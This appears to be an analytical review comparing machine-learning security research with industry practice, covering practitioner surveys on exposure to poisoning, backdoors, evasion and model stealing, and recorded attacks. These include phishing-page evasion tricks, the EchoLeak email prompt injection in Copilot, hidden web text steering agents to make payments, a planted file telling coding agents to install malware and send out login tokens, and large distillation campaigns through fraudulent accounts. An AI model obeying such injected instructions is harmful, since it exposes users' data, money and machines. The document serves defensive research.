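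The amount of public data that researchers study most was therefore the least common in practice. Most operators who answered used either little or no public data, or a great deal. Among those who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public data, but 10% got more than three-quarters of their training data from public sources. Companies in that 10% can secure their databases well and still fill them with material that strangers wrote.

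Poisoning can still do harm despite the mismatch, because an attack that needs to alter 5% of the data also works on a system where the attacker could alter half. Grosse and colleagues count such an attack as matching the 20.4% of systems in the lowest range, but 40.6% of systems draw at least 5% of their data from public sources. The public share is, however, a generous estimate of what one attacker could change. Someone who edits a few web pages controls only a small part of what a company collects from the web, and the company may filter out the altered pages. Grosse and colleagues did not ask about such checks. Both points make attacks that alter very little data the most informative to study, and Grosse and colleagues cite several papers in which the attacker alters less than 3%.

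Backdoors can also come in a model that someone else published. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned a third-party model, meaning they trained it further on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The 4.7% figure for backdoors is therefore a poor guide to the overall risk, since it covers only attackers who can access the data directly. Of the 32 backdoor papers, 12 studied a victim who fine-tunes an external model.

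### How many queries an attacker could send

Grosse and colleagues compared the number of queries each attack needed with the number that operators allowed. For this comparison, they relied on Mahmood and colleagues' review of black-box evasion and Oliynyk and colleagues' review of model stealing.

| Number of queries | Evasion papers that needed it | Model stealing papers that needed it | Respondents who allowed it |
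|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | – | – | 15.6% |
| No answer | – | – | 19.1% |

Most operators allowed no queries, a few, or an unlimited number. Research concentrated on the range between a few and unlimited. The attacks in eight of the 11 evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that only 4.8% of respondents reported. The attacks in 25 of the 40 model stealing papers needed between 100 and 100,000. Grosse and colleagues suggest that this middle range became popular because researchers were competing to reduce the number of queries.

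In their slides, Grosse and colleagues describe the evasion figures as queries per attacked input, but operators were asked about total queries over the model's lifetime. An attacker who needs 500 queries to get one spam message past a filter needs far more to run a campaign, unless the same trick works again. For attacks that must be repeated, researchers therefore assume more queries than the table suggests.

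In another respect, the table makes research look less realistic than it is. An attack that needs 500 queries works on any system that allows at least 500, including one without a limit. Grosse and colleagues apply this reasoning to attacks that need fewer than 100 queries and conclude that these could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems. The lower figure covers systems that allow at least 100 queries, and the upper one adds those that allow fewer. Few operators set a limit in the middle range, but by the same reasoning the eight evasion attacks in that range could target at least the 24.1% of systems that allow more than 1,000 queries.

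Grosse and colleagues still advise researchers to aim for fewer than 100 queries. They think a security assessment should not depend on a setting that can change overnight, and an operator with no query limit can easily add one. This is good advice for attack research, but the current setting matters a great deal to someone assessing a particular product, because it is the one an attacker will face.

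They also found no statistically significant correlation between the number of queries an operator allowed and the complexity of the model, which they measured roughly by input size. A large model may take more queries to copy than a small one, so a limit that protects a large model could be too high to protect a small one.

### Small inputs, expert knowledge and time

Research and practice also differed in the size of the inputs. More than half of the respondents worked with inputs that had few features, with 27.2% using between 10 and 100 and 25.8% between 100 and 1,000. These sizes match some standard research datasets, including small tables of measurements and the handwritten digits of MNIST. Inputs as large as those in ImageNet, a collection of photographs that many researchers use, were uncommon in the sample.

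Respondents often described systems with few features but between 100,000 and 100 million training samples. Grosse and colleagues know of no thorough research on the security of such systems. Results from image classifiers may not carry over to them, because an attacker can spread tiny changes over thousands of pixels in an image but has far fewer inputs to change in a form with 40 fields.

Some of those fields may also be hard to change convincingly. Of the respondents, 37.8% worked with domain experts, such as doctors on a medical project, and another 4% wanted an expert but had not found one. If a team needs a doctor to make sense of its data, an attacker may need similar knowledge to invent a plausible patient record. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether systems with expert input are harder to attack.

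Time limits restrict which defences practitioners can use. Of the respondents, 35.8% needed results in real time, and only 11% said time did not matter. A defence that takes several seconds to examine each input would be useless in many of their products, even if it performed well in a paper.

Most respondents (88.8%) also used open-source code to develop their models, and 36.5% used proprietary tools. Researchers have shown that a tampered library can sabotage training by changing the order of the training data or the model's initial parameters. The attacker must first get the library onto the victim's machine, an ordinary software-security problem that lies outside all six threat models.

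Energy-saving methods carry a related risk. Some let a model use less computation on easy inputs, and an attacker can craft inputs that force it to use the full amount. In the survey, 34.3% of respondents used energy-saving methods and another 24% sometimes did. Nobody yet knew whether an attack on one such method would also work on another.

### Security knowledge and exposure

Grosse and colleagues tested whether people who know more about security run less exposed systems. They compared eight properties of the projects, such as access to the training data and the number of permitted queries, with seven possible influences, including company size, team size and the respondent's experience. They used Spearman correlation, which measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. With 56 tests, some results would probably look significant by chance, so they divided the usual significance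 threshold of 0.05 by 56, which gives about 0.0009.

Neither general security knowledge nor knowledge of AI security correlated with any of the eight properties. The only clear correlations were with the use of public data. Respondents with more AI experience took less of their training data from public sources (a correlation of −0.23), as did companies whose AI projects were further advanced (−0.24). Both groups also took less of their test data from public sources. These correlations are weak, and they don't show that experience causes teams to avoid public data, because a company with established products may have more data of its own.

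Grosse and colleagues suspect that exposure depends on factors they did not measure, such as the business model, the application or the industry. This is plausible, since a company that sells predictions over the internet has to accept queries from customers, whatever its engineers know about model stealing. A manufacturer that uses a model to inspect its own parts has no reason to accept queries from outsiders.

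They then argue that security is not a primary influence on exposure and that regulation is therefore necessary to prevent incidents. This goes further than the evidence allows. They measured knowledge by how many years the respondent had worked in a field, but a security team elsewhere in the company could have decided who had access to the model, and the respondent may have had no say. A company can also consider security carefully and still decide to open its model to the public.

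Their argument about how regulation should work is stronger. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names poisoning and evasion among the attacks that providers must address with technical measures "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues call this qualifier crucial because access varies so much that not every threat model applies to every system. For example, requiring every operator to defend against white-box evasion would do little for the many companies whose parameters never leave their servers, except protect them if the parameters leaked.

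### Real threats and generous assumptions

Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are relevant in practice, since for each one some respondents ran a system that met the requirements. They also find that research often assumes that attackers have more access than they do in practice, especially in the share of training data they can alter and the number of queries they can send. In the slides, they write more bluntly that AI security research "is not based on practical settings", and add on the next line that "We could have been doing worse".

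Both halves are fair, but they need different evidence. The first half was always likely to be true, because a handful of systems is enough to show that a threat model applies somewhere. The second half depends on how common the assumed conditions are, and the support for it varies by attack. It is well supported for attacks that assume direct access to training data or white-box access. The support is weaker for attacks that rely on queries, because systems with no query limit meet even the most demanding assumptions.

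Grosse and colleagues think researchers should keep studying the six attacks. Even if only a small portion of companies match the assumptions in research papers, they argue, those companies' systems need defending. They recommend more work on attackers with fewer resources, who can alter less than 10% of the training data or send fewer than 100 queries. They also want more research on attackers who can observe a model's outputs but cannot choose its inputs. For model stealing, this setting applied to about 10% of the sample, and few researchers had studied it.

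Their results may also help explain why practitioners report few attacks on their models. If most companies give outsiders little access, attackers have few opportunities. Or companies may fail to notice the attacks. Grosse and colleagues asked respondents how likely they were to notice one, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

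## What practitioner surveys can and cannot establish

A survey of practitioners can show how common each kind of access is if it asks about facts the respondents know. It can't show whether an attack would succeed, and its percentages are reliable only if the people who answered resemble those who didn't. The 271-person survey by Grosse and colleagues supports a broad contrast between the third of systems that outsiders can query and the few whose parameters they can get, but no finer comparisons. Surveys of what practitioners fear reveal little about what an attacker can access.

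### Bounding the share of exposed systems

Grosse and colleagues estimate that a black-box evasion attack needing fewer than 100 queries could target between 28.8% and 44.4% of the systems in their sample. They give a range because respondents chose a band of query numbers instead of giving an exact limit, and a system in the band below 100 might allow 12 queries or 99.

Both bounds treat the 19.1% who didn't answer as closed. Treating them as open gives a third figure.

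| Systems counted as open | Shares | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Those allowing 100 to 1,000 queries, 1,000 to 100,000, more than 100,000, or any number | 4.8 + 7.4 + 1.1 + 15.5 = 28.8% | 13 + 20 + 3 + 42 = 78 |
| The same, plus all those allowing fewer than 100 | 28.8 + 15.6 = 44.4% | 78 + 42 = 120 |
| The same, plus all who gave no answer | 44.4 + 19.1 = 63.5% | 120 + 52 = 172 |

The numbers of respondents can be calculated from the percentages, even where Grosse and colleagues report the percentages slightly inconsistently. Their table gives the "under 100" and "no limit" groups as 15.5% and 15.6%, but their text swaps the two figures. Both groups must have had 42 members, because no other whole number out of 271 comes close to either percentage.

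Without any assumption about the missing answers, the range is therefore 28.8% to 63.5%. The missing answers add 19.1 points to its width and the imprecise band adds 15.6, so persuading more people to answer would have narrowed it more than offering finer bands. If the 52 people who skipped the question had systems like those of the 219 who answered, the range would be 36% to 55% (78 to 120 out of 219).

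Grosse and colleagues' table lists 36.5% of operators as allowing no queries, but the lowest answer on the printed questionnaire is "fewer than 10". The 36.5% almost certainly gave that answer, because the paper mentions elsewhere three groups of respondents who chose it, and together they make up 26.3% of the sample, too many to fit in the 15.5% band. The 44.4% ceiling therefore applies to attacks that need between 10 and 100 queries. An attacker who prepares an input on a substitute model may need to submit it only once, and for that attack the ceiling rises to 80.9% even before counting the missing answers.

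### Who answered, and about which systems

Grosse and colleagues give their sample a margin of error of around 6% at 95% confidence. This matches the standard formula for a share p in a sample of n people:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

With n = 271 and p = 0.5, which gives the widest margin, the margin of error is 6.0 percentage points. The formula assumes a random sample of the whole population, but Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, online groups and personal contacts. The margin therefore covers chance variation but not the possibility that volunteers run different systems from everyone else. Grosse and colleagues note that a margin of 2% would require several thousand participants, but recruiting them through the same channels would leave the same bias.

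Grosse and colleagues compared their respondents with those in a large 2021 survey by Kaggle, a website for data scientists, and found a similar mix of genders, ages and degrees. Their slides call the sample representative of AI engineers. The comparison supports that claim on gender, age and education, but two groups of engineers who match on these could still give outsiders very different access to their models. The sample also leans towards Europe and includes only English speakers.

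Another difficulty is that the 4.1% of systems open to white-box evasion belonged to only 11 of 271 respondents. Even in a random sample, that count would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2.3% to 7.1%. Black-box evasion was possible against roughly eight times as many systems, but the ratio ranges from about 5 to 15 across that interval. White-box access is clearly rarer, but the white-box count is too small to establish a ratio as precise as eight.

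Each respondent described one system, and those with several projects were told to stick to one, "for example your favorite". An engineer's favourite project may not be typical of what the company runs, and a company with one model counts as much as a company with hundreds.

Only 51.7% of respondents had models in production, so some of the others must have been describing access they planned or guessed at. If outsiders could query only the systems in production, the 34.6% open to black-box evasion would amount to 67% of those systems. This is an extreme case, and Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between a project's stage and the number of queries it allowed. Separate figures for systems in production would still be more useful to someone defending such a system.

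### Questions that don't match the attacks

One of the survey's main findings is that few systems take 10 to 30% of their training data from public sources, although most poisoning papers assume an attacker who alters that much. The answer options for this question jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a respondent with 20% public data had no correct answer. The missing options, between 15% and 25%, cover half of the range that Grosse and colleagues call the least common. This gap appears in both the published questionnaire and the preprint.

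The gap weakens the finding but doesn't overturn it. Someone with 20% public data might have chosen a neighbouring band. Grosse and colleagues may still have counted that person, since they marked their figures for 10 to 30% and for more than 30% as upper estimates. The two estimates overlap, because all the shares for this question add up to 112.4%. But a respondent who chose "I don't know" or skipped the question because no option fitted would have dropped out of the range. The published figures don't show how many did.

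The query figures have a different mismatch. Operators reported totals for a model's lifetime, while papers on evasion count the queries needed for each attacked input. If a system allows Q queries in total and an attack needs q per input, the attacker can get at most Q/q inputs past the model. With a limit of 1,000 queries and an attack that needs 500 per input, the attacker can get at most two inputs through, which may be enough for someone who needs only one fraudulent payment to succeed. Papers on model stealing don't have this mismatch, because they count all the queries needed to copy the model.

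Few operators set a lifetime limit. A company that allows each account 100 queries a day allows 36,500 a year, and one engineer might have answered "100" while another worked out the total. The question also doesn't specify whether "a third party" means a single account or all outsiders together.

The term "third party" also causes problems in the questions about access. In their paper, Grosse and colleagues treat employees and clients as insiders, but the printed questionnaire doesn't define the term, so some respondents may have counted their customers as third parties. If respondents did follow the paper's definition, the results leave out dishonest employees and clients, as well as anyone who steals their passwords. A respondent to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the earlier survey of 139 practitioners, described such a case, in which a partner's employees felt threatened by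 automation and stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. A company in that position could truthfully say that third parties had no access to its data.

The answers date from mid-2023, before most products built on language models existed, so the percentages can't be applied to those products. None of the questions covered where outsiders could put text that the model will read, which is the access an indirect prompt injection requires. The closest question was about the share of "test data" that came from public sources, and "test data" is ambiguous.

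Leaving out insiders, stolen passwords and unanswered questions makes systems look less exposed than they are, while treating a lifetime query limit as if it applied to each input makes them look more exposed. These errors won't cancel out exactly, but none of them is likely to reverse the finding that query access is common and access to parameters is rare.

### What practitioners fear

Other researchers have asked practitioners what they know about attacks on machine learning and how much these attacks worry them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed practitioners for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, as did Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* and Mink and colleagues (2023). For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed staff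 in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network for attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used a short online questionnaire. Boenisch and colleagues (2021) also studied practitioners' awareness of threats, though later papers report different numbers of participants for that study.

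| Study | Sample | Subject of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations, mostly in security-sensitive fields; a developer and a security specialist at each | Tools in place and the most damaging attack |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners according to *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 72 according to Kakkad and colleagues | Awareness of security and privacy threats |
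| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners | How they picture a machine-learning system and its weak points |
| *Machine Learning Security in Industry* | 139 practitioners | Attacks experienced and the relevance of particular attacks |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Obstacles to defending machine learning |
| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | Background and concern about attacks |
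| Thurner and colleagues | 25 security-operations staff at 17 organisations, January 2025 to April 2026 | Uses and risks of language models in their work |

The studies agree that practitioners know little about these attacks. Only five of the 28 organisations told Kumar and colleagues that they had a working knowledge of them, and one security analyst called the subject "futuristic" compared with everyday phishing and malware. Boenisch and colleagues also found low awareness, and Mink and colleagues' interviewees had little exposure to the attacks or to tools for dealing with them. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often confuse attacks on machine learning with other security problems. Their interviewees also thought about the security of whole workflows rather than single models, which is what critics of the research papers want.

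Kumar and colleagues' most quoted result shows how a survey's headline figure can include missing answers. Their findings section reports that 22 of 25 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models, leaving out three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer. Their introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. The simplest explanation is that the introduction counts those three as lacking tools. Depending on how many of the three did lack them, the figure is between 22 and 25 of 28, or 79% to 89%, so most of the organisations lacked the right tools either way.

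Each of the 28 organisations also chose which of 11 types of attack would affect it most. Ten chose poisoning, six model stealing and only two adversarial examples, which are used for evasion. (The reported choices add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.) In the 271-person survey, 6.6% of respondents let third parties access their training data directly, while about a third ran systems open to black-box evasion. Far more of the organisations were worried about poisoning than evasion, although outsiders could attempt evasion against far more of the systems in the survey.

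These results are compatible because Kumar and colleagues asked about harm, while Grosse and colleagues asked about access. A bank may reasonably consider poisoning the most harmful attack on its model and also restrict access to its training data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked high partly because of the publicity around Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within a day.

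Answers about risk also depend on who is answering. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, people who already knew about attacks on machine learning rated them as more relevant, and staff at security companies were more worried about backdoors than other respondents were. Kakkad and colleagues likewise found more concern among people with a background in security, but with 12 respondents the result is fragile. They ran six tests at the usual threshold of 0.05. If they had corrected for the number of tests, as Grosse and colleagues did in their survey, only the result for a background in privacy would have remained significant.

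As a check, the 139-person survey included a made-up attack alongside the real ones, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Respondents rated it significantly lower than the real attacks, so they weren't answering at random, but some still rated it as highly relevant. A team that ranked threats by such ratings might defend against an attack that doesn't exist.

The most useful answers in that survey were respondents' reasons for dismissing an attack. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning, given 14 times, was that outsiders couldn't access the training data. For evasion, 11 respondents said that an attacker couldn't access the model's inputs. Both reasons describe how a system is set up, so they could be used directly in a threat model. The written reasons also revealed a misunderstanding that ratings alone would have hidden, since five other replies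 about evasion referred to training data, which evasion doesn't affect.

The choice of questions can hide a concern, as interviews by Thurner and colleagues show. They asked security staff to assess five risks of using language models: made-up information, bias, declining performance over time, over-reliance and data leaks. They left out prompt injection because they wanted the list to cover consequences rather than attack techniques, but participants kept bringing it up. A questionnaire with only those five options would have made it look as if nobody was worried about prompt injection. A company still can't learn from the interviews how easily an attacker could inject text into its own product. One question on the researchers' screening form is more helpful for that, because it recorded whether participants used a public cloud service, a private cloud or a model on their own servers.

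Survey answers about perceived risk can help a company decide what to teach its staff, and may show what it most wants to protect. Only answers about how its systems are configured can show what an attacker could reach and do.

### How 77% of companies came to report an AI breach

HiddenLayer (2024), which sells security products for AI, surveyed 150 IT security and data science leaders and reported that 77% of companies had identified breaches to their AI in the past year. Other surveys produced much lower figures. HackerOne, which sells security testing for AI, commissioned a survey of 300 US IT and security professionals in April 2024. A third reported an incident, according to Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, 17.3% of respondents had experienced a circumvention of their AI systems.

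Much of the difference may come from what people count. In a later HiddenLayer survey, 45% identified breaches from malware in models downloaded from public repositories, 33% from chatbots and 21% from third-party applications. An infected download is a real security problem, but it attacks the computer that opens the file, and the attacker doesn't have to fool or copy a model. Yet Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, lists malware delivery among the types of attack on AI in its report on the 2024 survey.

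In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, the researchers asked the 24 people who made up the 17.3% to describe what had happened. Five described attacks on machine learning, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave no usable answer. Counting only the first five lowers the figure to 3.6% of the sample. Two of those five had seen self-driving cars misread images and doubted that anyone had caused it deliberately. Excluding them leaves three people, or 2.2%. If all nine people without usable answers had also experienced attacks on machine learning, the total would be at most 14 people, or 10.1%, including the original five.

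The unit matters too. HiddenLayer's percentage is a share of companies, and Carrier Management reports that the companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production. Suppose that each model has the same independent chance p of a breach in a year. The chance that a company with 1,689 models has at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^1689,

which equals 77% when p is about 0.09%. Real companies differ in size and breaches aren't independent, so this is no estimate of the true rate. But it shows that 77% of companies could report a breach in a year when more than 999 out of every 1,000 models had none. Someone assessing a single product needs the rate per system.

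The sample size is also uncertain. HiddenLayer gives it as 150 people and Carrier Management as 50, which is probably a misprint. HiddenLayer and HackerOne both profit if companies worry about AI security, which is a good reason to ask for the exact questions and recruitment method before using their numbers, though the numbers aren't necessarily wrong. A defender can't learn from either company's figure what access an attacker would have.

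### Grounding a threat model in a survey

The following procedure can avoid most of these problems for a researcher studying how common an attacker's assumed access is, or for a large company comparing its own products. A company with a single product can use the same questions as a checklist and skip the steps on percentages.

1. Ask about each component separately, including the training data, parameters, inputs, outputs and any connected tools. For each one, ask whether the general public, paying customers, business partners and employees can read, change or query it. Spelling out these groups avoids the confusion over "third party".

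2. Set the answer bands by what the attacks need. If the attacks of interest take 1, 50 and 500 queries, the bands should change at those numbers. Leave no gaps, state the period and whether the limit applies to each account, and offer "none" and "don't know" as separate answers.

3. Keep each respondent's answers together. In the 271-person survey, 6.6% gave third parties access to training data and 44.4% allowed ten or more queries. Multiplying the two suggests that 2.9% allowed both, as a backdoor attacker requires. The true figure was 4.7%, because operators who open one component are more likely to open another. With only the separate totals, a researcher could say no more than that the answer lay between 0 and 6.6%.

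4. Report bounds for missing answers. If a of N respondents are exposed and m didn't answer, the share lies between a/N and (a + m)/N.

5. Weight systems by their users or by the value they handle, and publish the unweighted share next to the weighted one. If nine internal tools have 100 users each and one public chatbot has 100,000, an attack that works only on the chatbot affects 10% of the systems but 99% of the users.

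6. Check some of the answers technically, with the operator's permission. A tester can try to download the parameters from an outside account, or send queries until something stops them. The sample for checking should include systems that respondents described as closed, because mistakes there matter most for rare kinds of access. Suppose that 10% of the systems described as open turn out to be closed and 5% of those described as closed turn out to be open. A reported share of 34.6% would hardly move (34.4%), but a reported 4.1% would double to 8.5%.

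7. Repeat the survey with the same wording. Grosse and colleagues call their own results a momentary picture, and an operator can change a query limit overnight. A company should also ask again whenever it connects a new tool or data source.

The questions themselves have to change for an *agent*, meaning a language model that can use tools and carry out a series of actions. Five sample questions for a company that runs one might be:

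| Question | Possible answers | What the answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Where can someone without an account put text that the agent will read? | Emails; web pages; shared documents; results from other tools; nowhere; don't know | Access for indirect prompt injection |
| What can the agent do without a person's approval? | Read private data; send messages outside the company; spend money; change or delete records; run code; none of these; don't know | The harm an attacker could cause by steering it |
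| In a single task, can the agent read text from outsiders, see private data and send information out? | All three; any two (state which); one or none; don't know | Whether injected text could lead to data theft |
| How many attempts can one account make in a day before the system blocks it or a person reviews it? | None; 1–9; 10–99; 100–999; 1,000 or more; no limit; don't know | The query budget of an attacker with an account |
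| Who can change the agent's instructions, stored memory, tools or underlying model? | For each one: the public; customers; suppliers; employees; nobody; don't know | Access for tampering, including by insiders or with stolen passwords |

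## Records of attacks on systems in use

In publicly recorded attacks, attackers have mostly used simple techniques. In 2022, some blurred the logos on phishing pages. More recently, attackers have hidden instructions in ordinary text and sent ordinary-looking questions through thousands of fraudulent accounts. None of these techniques requires knowing a model's parameters, which supports the criticism that research threat models are impractical. But some attackers have sent far more queries than most papers assume, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into another company's systems by exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

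### Facebook's four layers

The operational evidence available in 2022 comes from two case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues. One describes how Facebook fights spam, such as a pornographic image with text that lures people to click on a link. Most researchers would model this as a spammer trying to get past a single classifier that examines the post, and seeing at once whether the post got through. Facebook uses that classifier as the last of four lines of defence.

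- The *automation* layer looks for scripts and bots. It also stops attackers who query the system repeatedly over a short time, as many black-box attacks require.
- The *access* layer checks whether an account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since fake and hijacked accounts carry out most malicious activity.
- The *activity* layer looks at behaviour, including how fast an account acts and how it interacts with other users. Spammers have to behave differently from ordinary users to reach their goal.
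- The *application* layer examines the content itself for nudity, hate speech and other prohibited material. The deep-learning models that researchers usually attack work here. If the earlier layers have done their job, most of the remaining violations are small and come from real users.

A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught them. Suppose a spammer has ten possible tricks for each of the four layers, and only one trick works on each. If Facebook revealed which layer had blocked each attempt, the spammer could get past the layers one at a time, in at most 4 × 10 = 40 attempts. If the spammer learns only that the post failed, they may have to try up to 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations.

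Attackers can learn even less from Facebook's real system. Its layers share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may get a lower limit on how fast it can act. A separate component then decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a test for bots or wait. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times.

The case study's account of the design is good evidence that a threat model with one classifier leaves out most of what a spammer faces. It is much weaker evidence of how well the layers work, because the case study gives no figures for how much spam each layer stops and one of its authors worked for Facebook's parent company.

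### One hundred evasive phishing pages

For their other case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Two years earlier, the research firm Gartner had predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial examples.

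The search results make that prediction look badly wrong, but an incident database can't settle the question. Suppose that N attacks take place, defenders detect a share d of them, and somebody reports a share r of those. The database then receives

reports = N × d × r.

Eight reports could mean eight attacks, or 800 if defenders detect a tenth of attacks and report a tenth of those they detect. A report can establish that an attack happened, but nobody can work out how often attacks happen without knowing both fractions.

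The researchers therefore asked a cybersecurity company that runs a commercial phishing detector. The detector combines several image classifiers for tasks such as identifying logos, comparing pages visually and finding login forms. It gives each page a score, blocks or allows the page, and sends uncertain cases to human analysts. To test a page against the detector, a phisher would have to subscribe to the product, visit the page and wait to see whether it appeared on a blocklist.

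In July 2022, the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs. The researchers focused on the 40 domains that phishers most often imitated and started from 9,174 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Two researchers inspected screenshots of about 4,600 pages until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. The detector had marked the discarded pages as uncertain for other reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data.

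| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changing the style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding several forms or images | 10 |
| Changing the background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising login words, for example as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

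The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues caution that nobody can be certain how a page was made without asking the phisher, who could have computed a blur from a model's gradients or simply guessed that blurring would help. They still think it sensible to conclude that phishers choose easy methods that work over demanding calculations. They also published the 100 screenshots so other researchers can check their classification.

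A more serious weakness is that the sample includes only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised phishing page would have scored firmly in the safe range, and no analyst would have seen it. The study shows that many phishers use crude tricks with some success, but it can't rule out a smaller group that does better with more advanced ones.

About 2.2% of the inspected pages used crude tricks to evade the detector, so the full set of uncertain pages probably contained about 200 such pages. That is at most about 0.1% of the inputs the detector analysed that month.

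### Prompt injection in products

Prompt injection has since given attackers another simple method. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. According to *Copilot AI Bug Could Leak Sensitive Data via Email Prompts* (Dissent, 2025), an attacker needed only a well-phrased email to make Copilot leak sensitive data. The victim did not have to click on anything.

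The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot was an indirect prompt injection, so the attacker needed no account on the system. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it became public, and there was no evidence of malicious use, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

EchoLeak should be listed as a vulnerability rather than counted as an attack. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. This score measures how much damage the flaw could do and how easily, not how many people tried to exploit it.

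Someone who searched by category for attacks on machine learning would probably miss both records of this flaw. INCIBE files it under "command injection", a category from ordinary software security, and the version that Microsoft submitted to the vulnerability database GCVE uses a broader injection category.

By 2026, there was evidence of real attempts. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text intended to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Hidden instructions on a website prove that somebody tried to trick an agent, but an investigator would need a record of what an agent did after reading the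 page to prove that the trick worked.

In October 2026, a firm called Forever Security said it had found a malicious file in a customer's downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions for any coding agent that read it to install malware and send out the tokens that keep a user logged in. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the firm stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage and later reproduced it with two widely used agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The firm could not determine how the file had reached the computer but assumed that a compromised website had put it there.

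Forever Security and Zscaler both sell protection, so they have an interest in publicising such cases. Still, the cases resemble the phishing pages, in that the attackers wrote text and put it where a system would read it, and there is no sign that they computed anything from a model. The possible harm has changed, because a phishing page that gets past a detector still has to fool a person, whereas an agent that follows a hidden instruction may be able to spend money or run code itself.

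### Copying commercial models through thousands of accounts

The largest reported attacks on commercial models involve *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its model Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

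Google and OpenAI have reported similar attacks. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently aimed at copying the reasoning ability of its Gemini model in languages other than English. It said its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from 30 September 2026, describes an attempt to extract the reasoning that its models normally hide from users. *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), in the Russian security magazine Xakep, gives the figures from OpenAI's statement.

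| Target and alleged copier | Volume | Accounts or users | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, by DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | No separate figure | Anthropic |
| Claude, by Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Hundreds | Anthropic |
| Claude, by MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | No separate figure | Anthropic |
| Gemini, by an unnamed party | Over 100,000 prompts | No figure | Google |
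| OpenAI models, partly by people linked to Moonshot AI | Over 16,000 requests in two days | Over 4,000, with similar activity from 15,000 | Xakep |

These numbers weaken the criticism that research on model stealing assumes too many queries. Only ten of the 40 papers compared with the 271-person survey needed more than 100,000 queries, while the MiniMax campaign alone made at least 13 million. For large public language models, most of the papers assumed too few queries.

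The criticism still holds for many other systems. A researcher who steals a classifier tries to reproduce its decisions with as few queries as possible, while a company that wants training data for a general-purpose model has reason to collect as much as it can. A hospital with a private classifier and a dozen clients is unlikely to attract collection on that scale. These cases also do not refute Apruzzese and colleagues' own complaint about papers that let the attacker send any number of requests, because that complaint was about evasion.

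The number of accounts matters as much as the number of queries. Anthropic's totals average roughly 670 exchanges per account. If Anthropic had limited every account to 1,000 exchanges, 24,000 accounts could still have made 24 million, more than the campaigns used. The limit would have hindered Moonshot, which had only hundreds of accounts, but Moonshot could have opened more. In the busiest two days of the OpenAI campaign, users averaged about four requests each, so almost no limit that ordinary customers would tolerate could have stopped it. A query budget in a threat model therefore has to cover all the queries an attacker can send through every account they can obtain.

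Accounts are evidently easy to obtain. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, but resellers offer it through large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace any that are banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to detect. Facebook's access and activity layers address the same problem. The copiers got millions of exchanges past Anthropic's defences before it stopped them.

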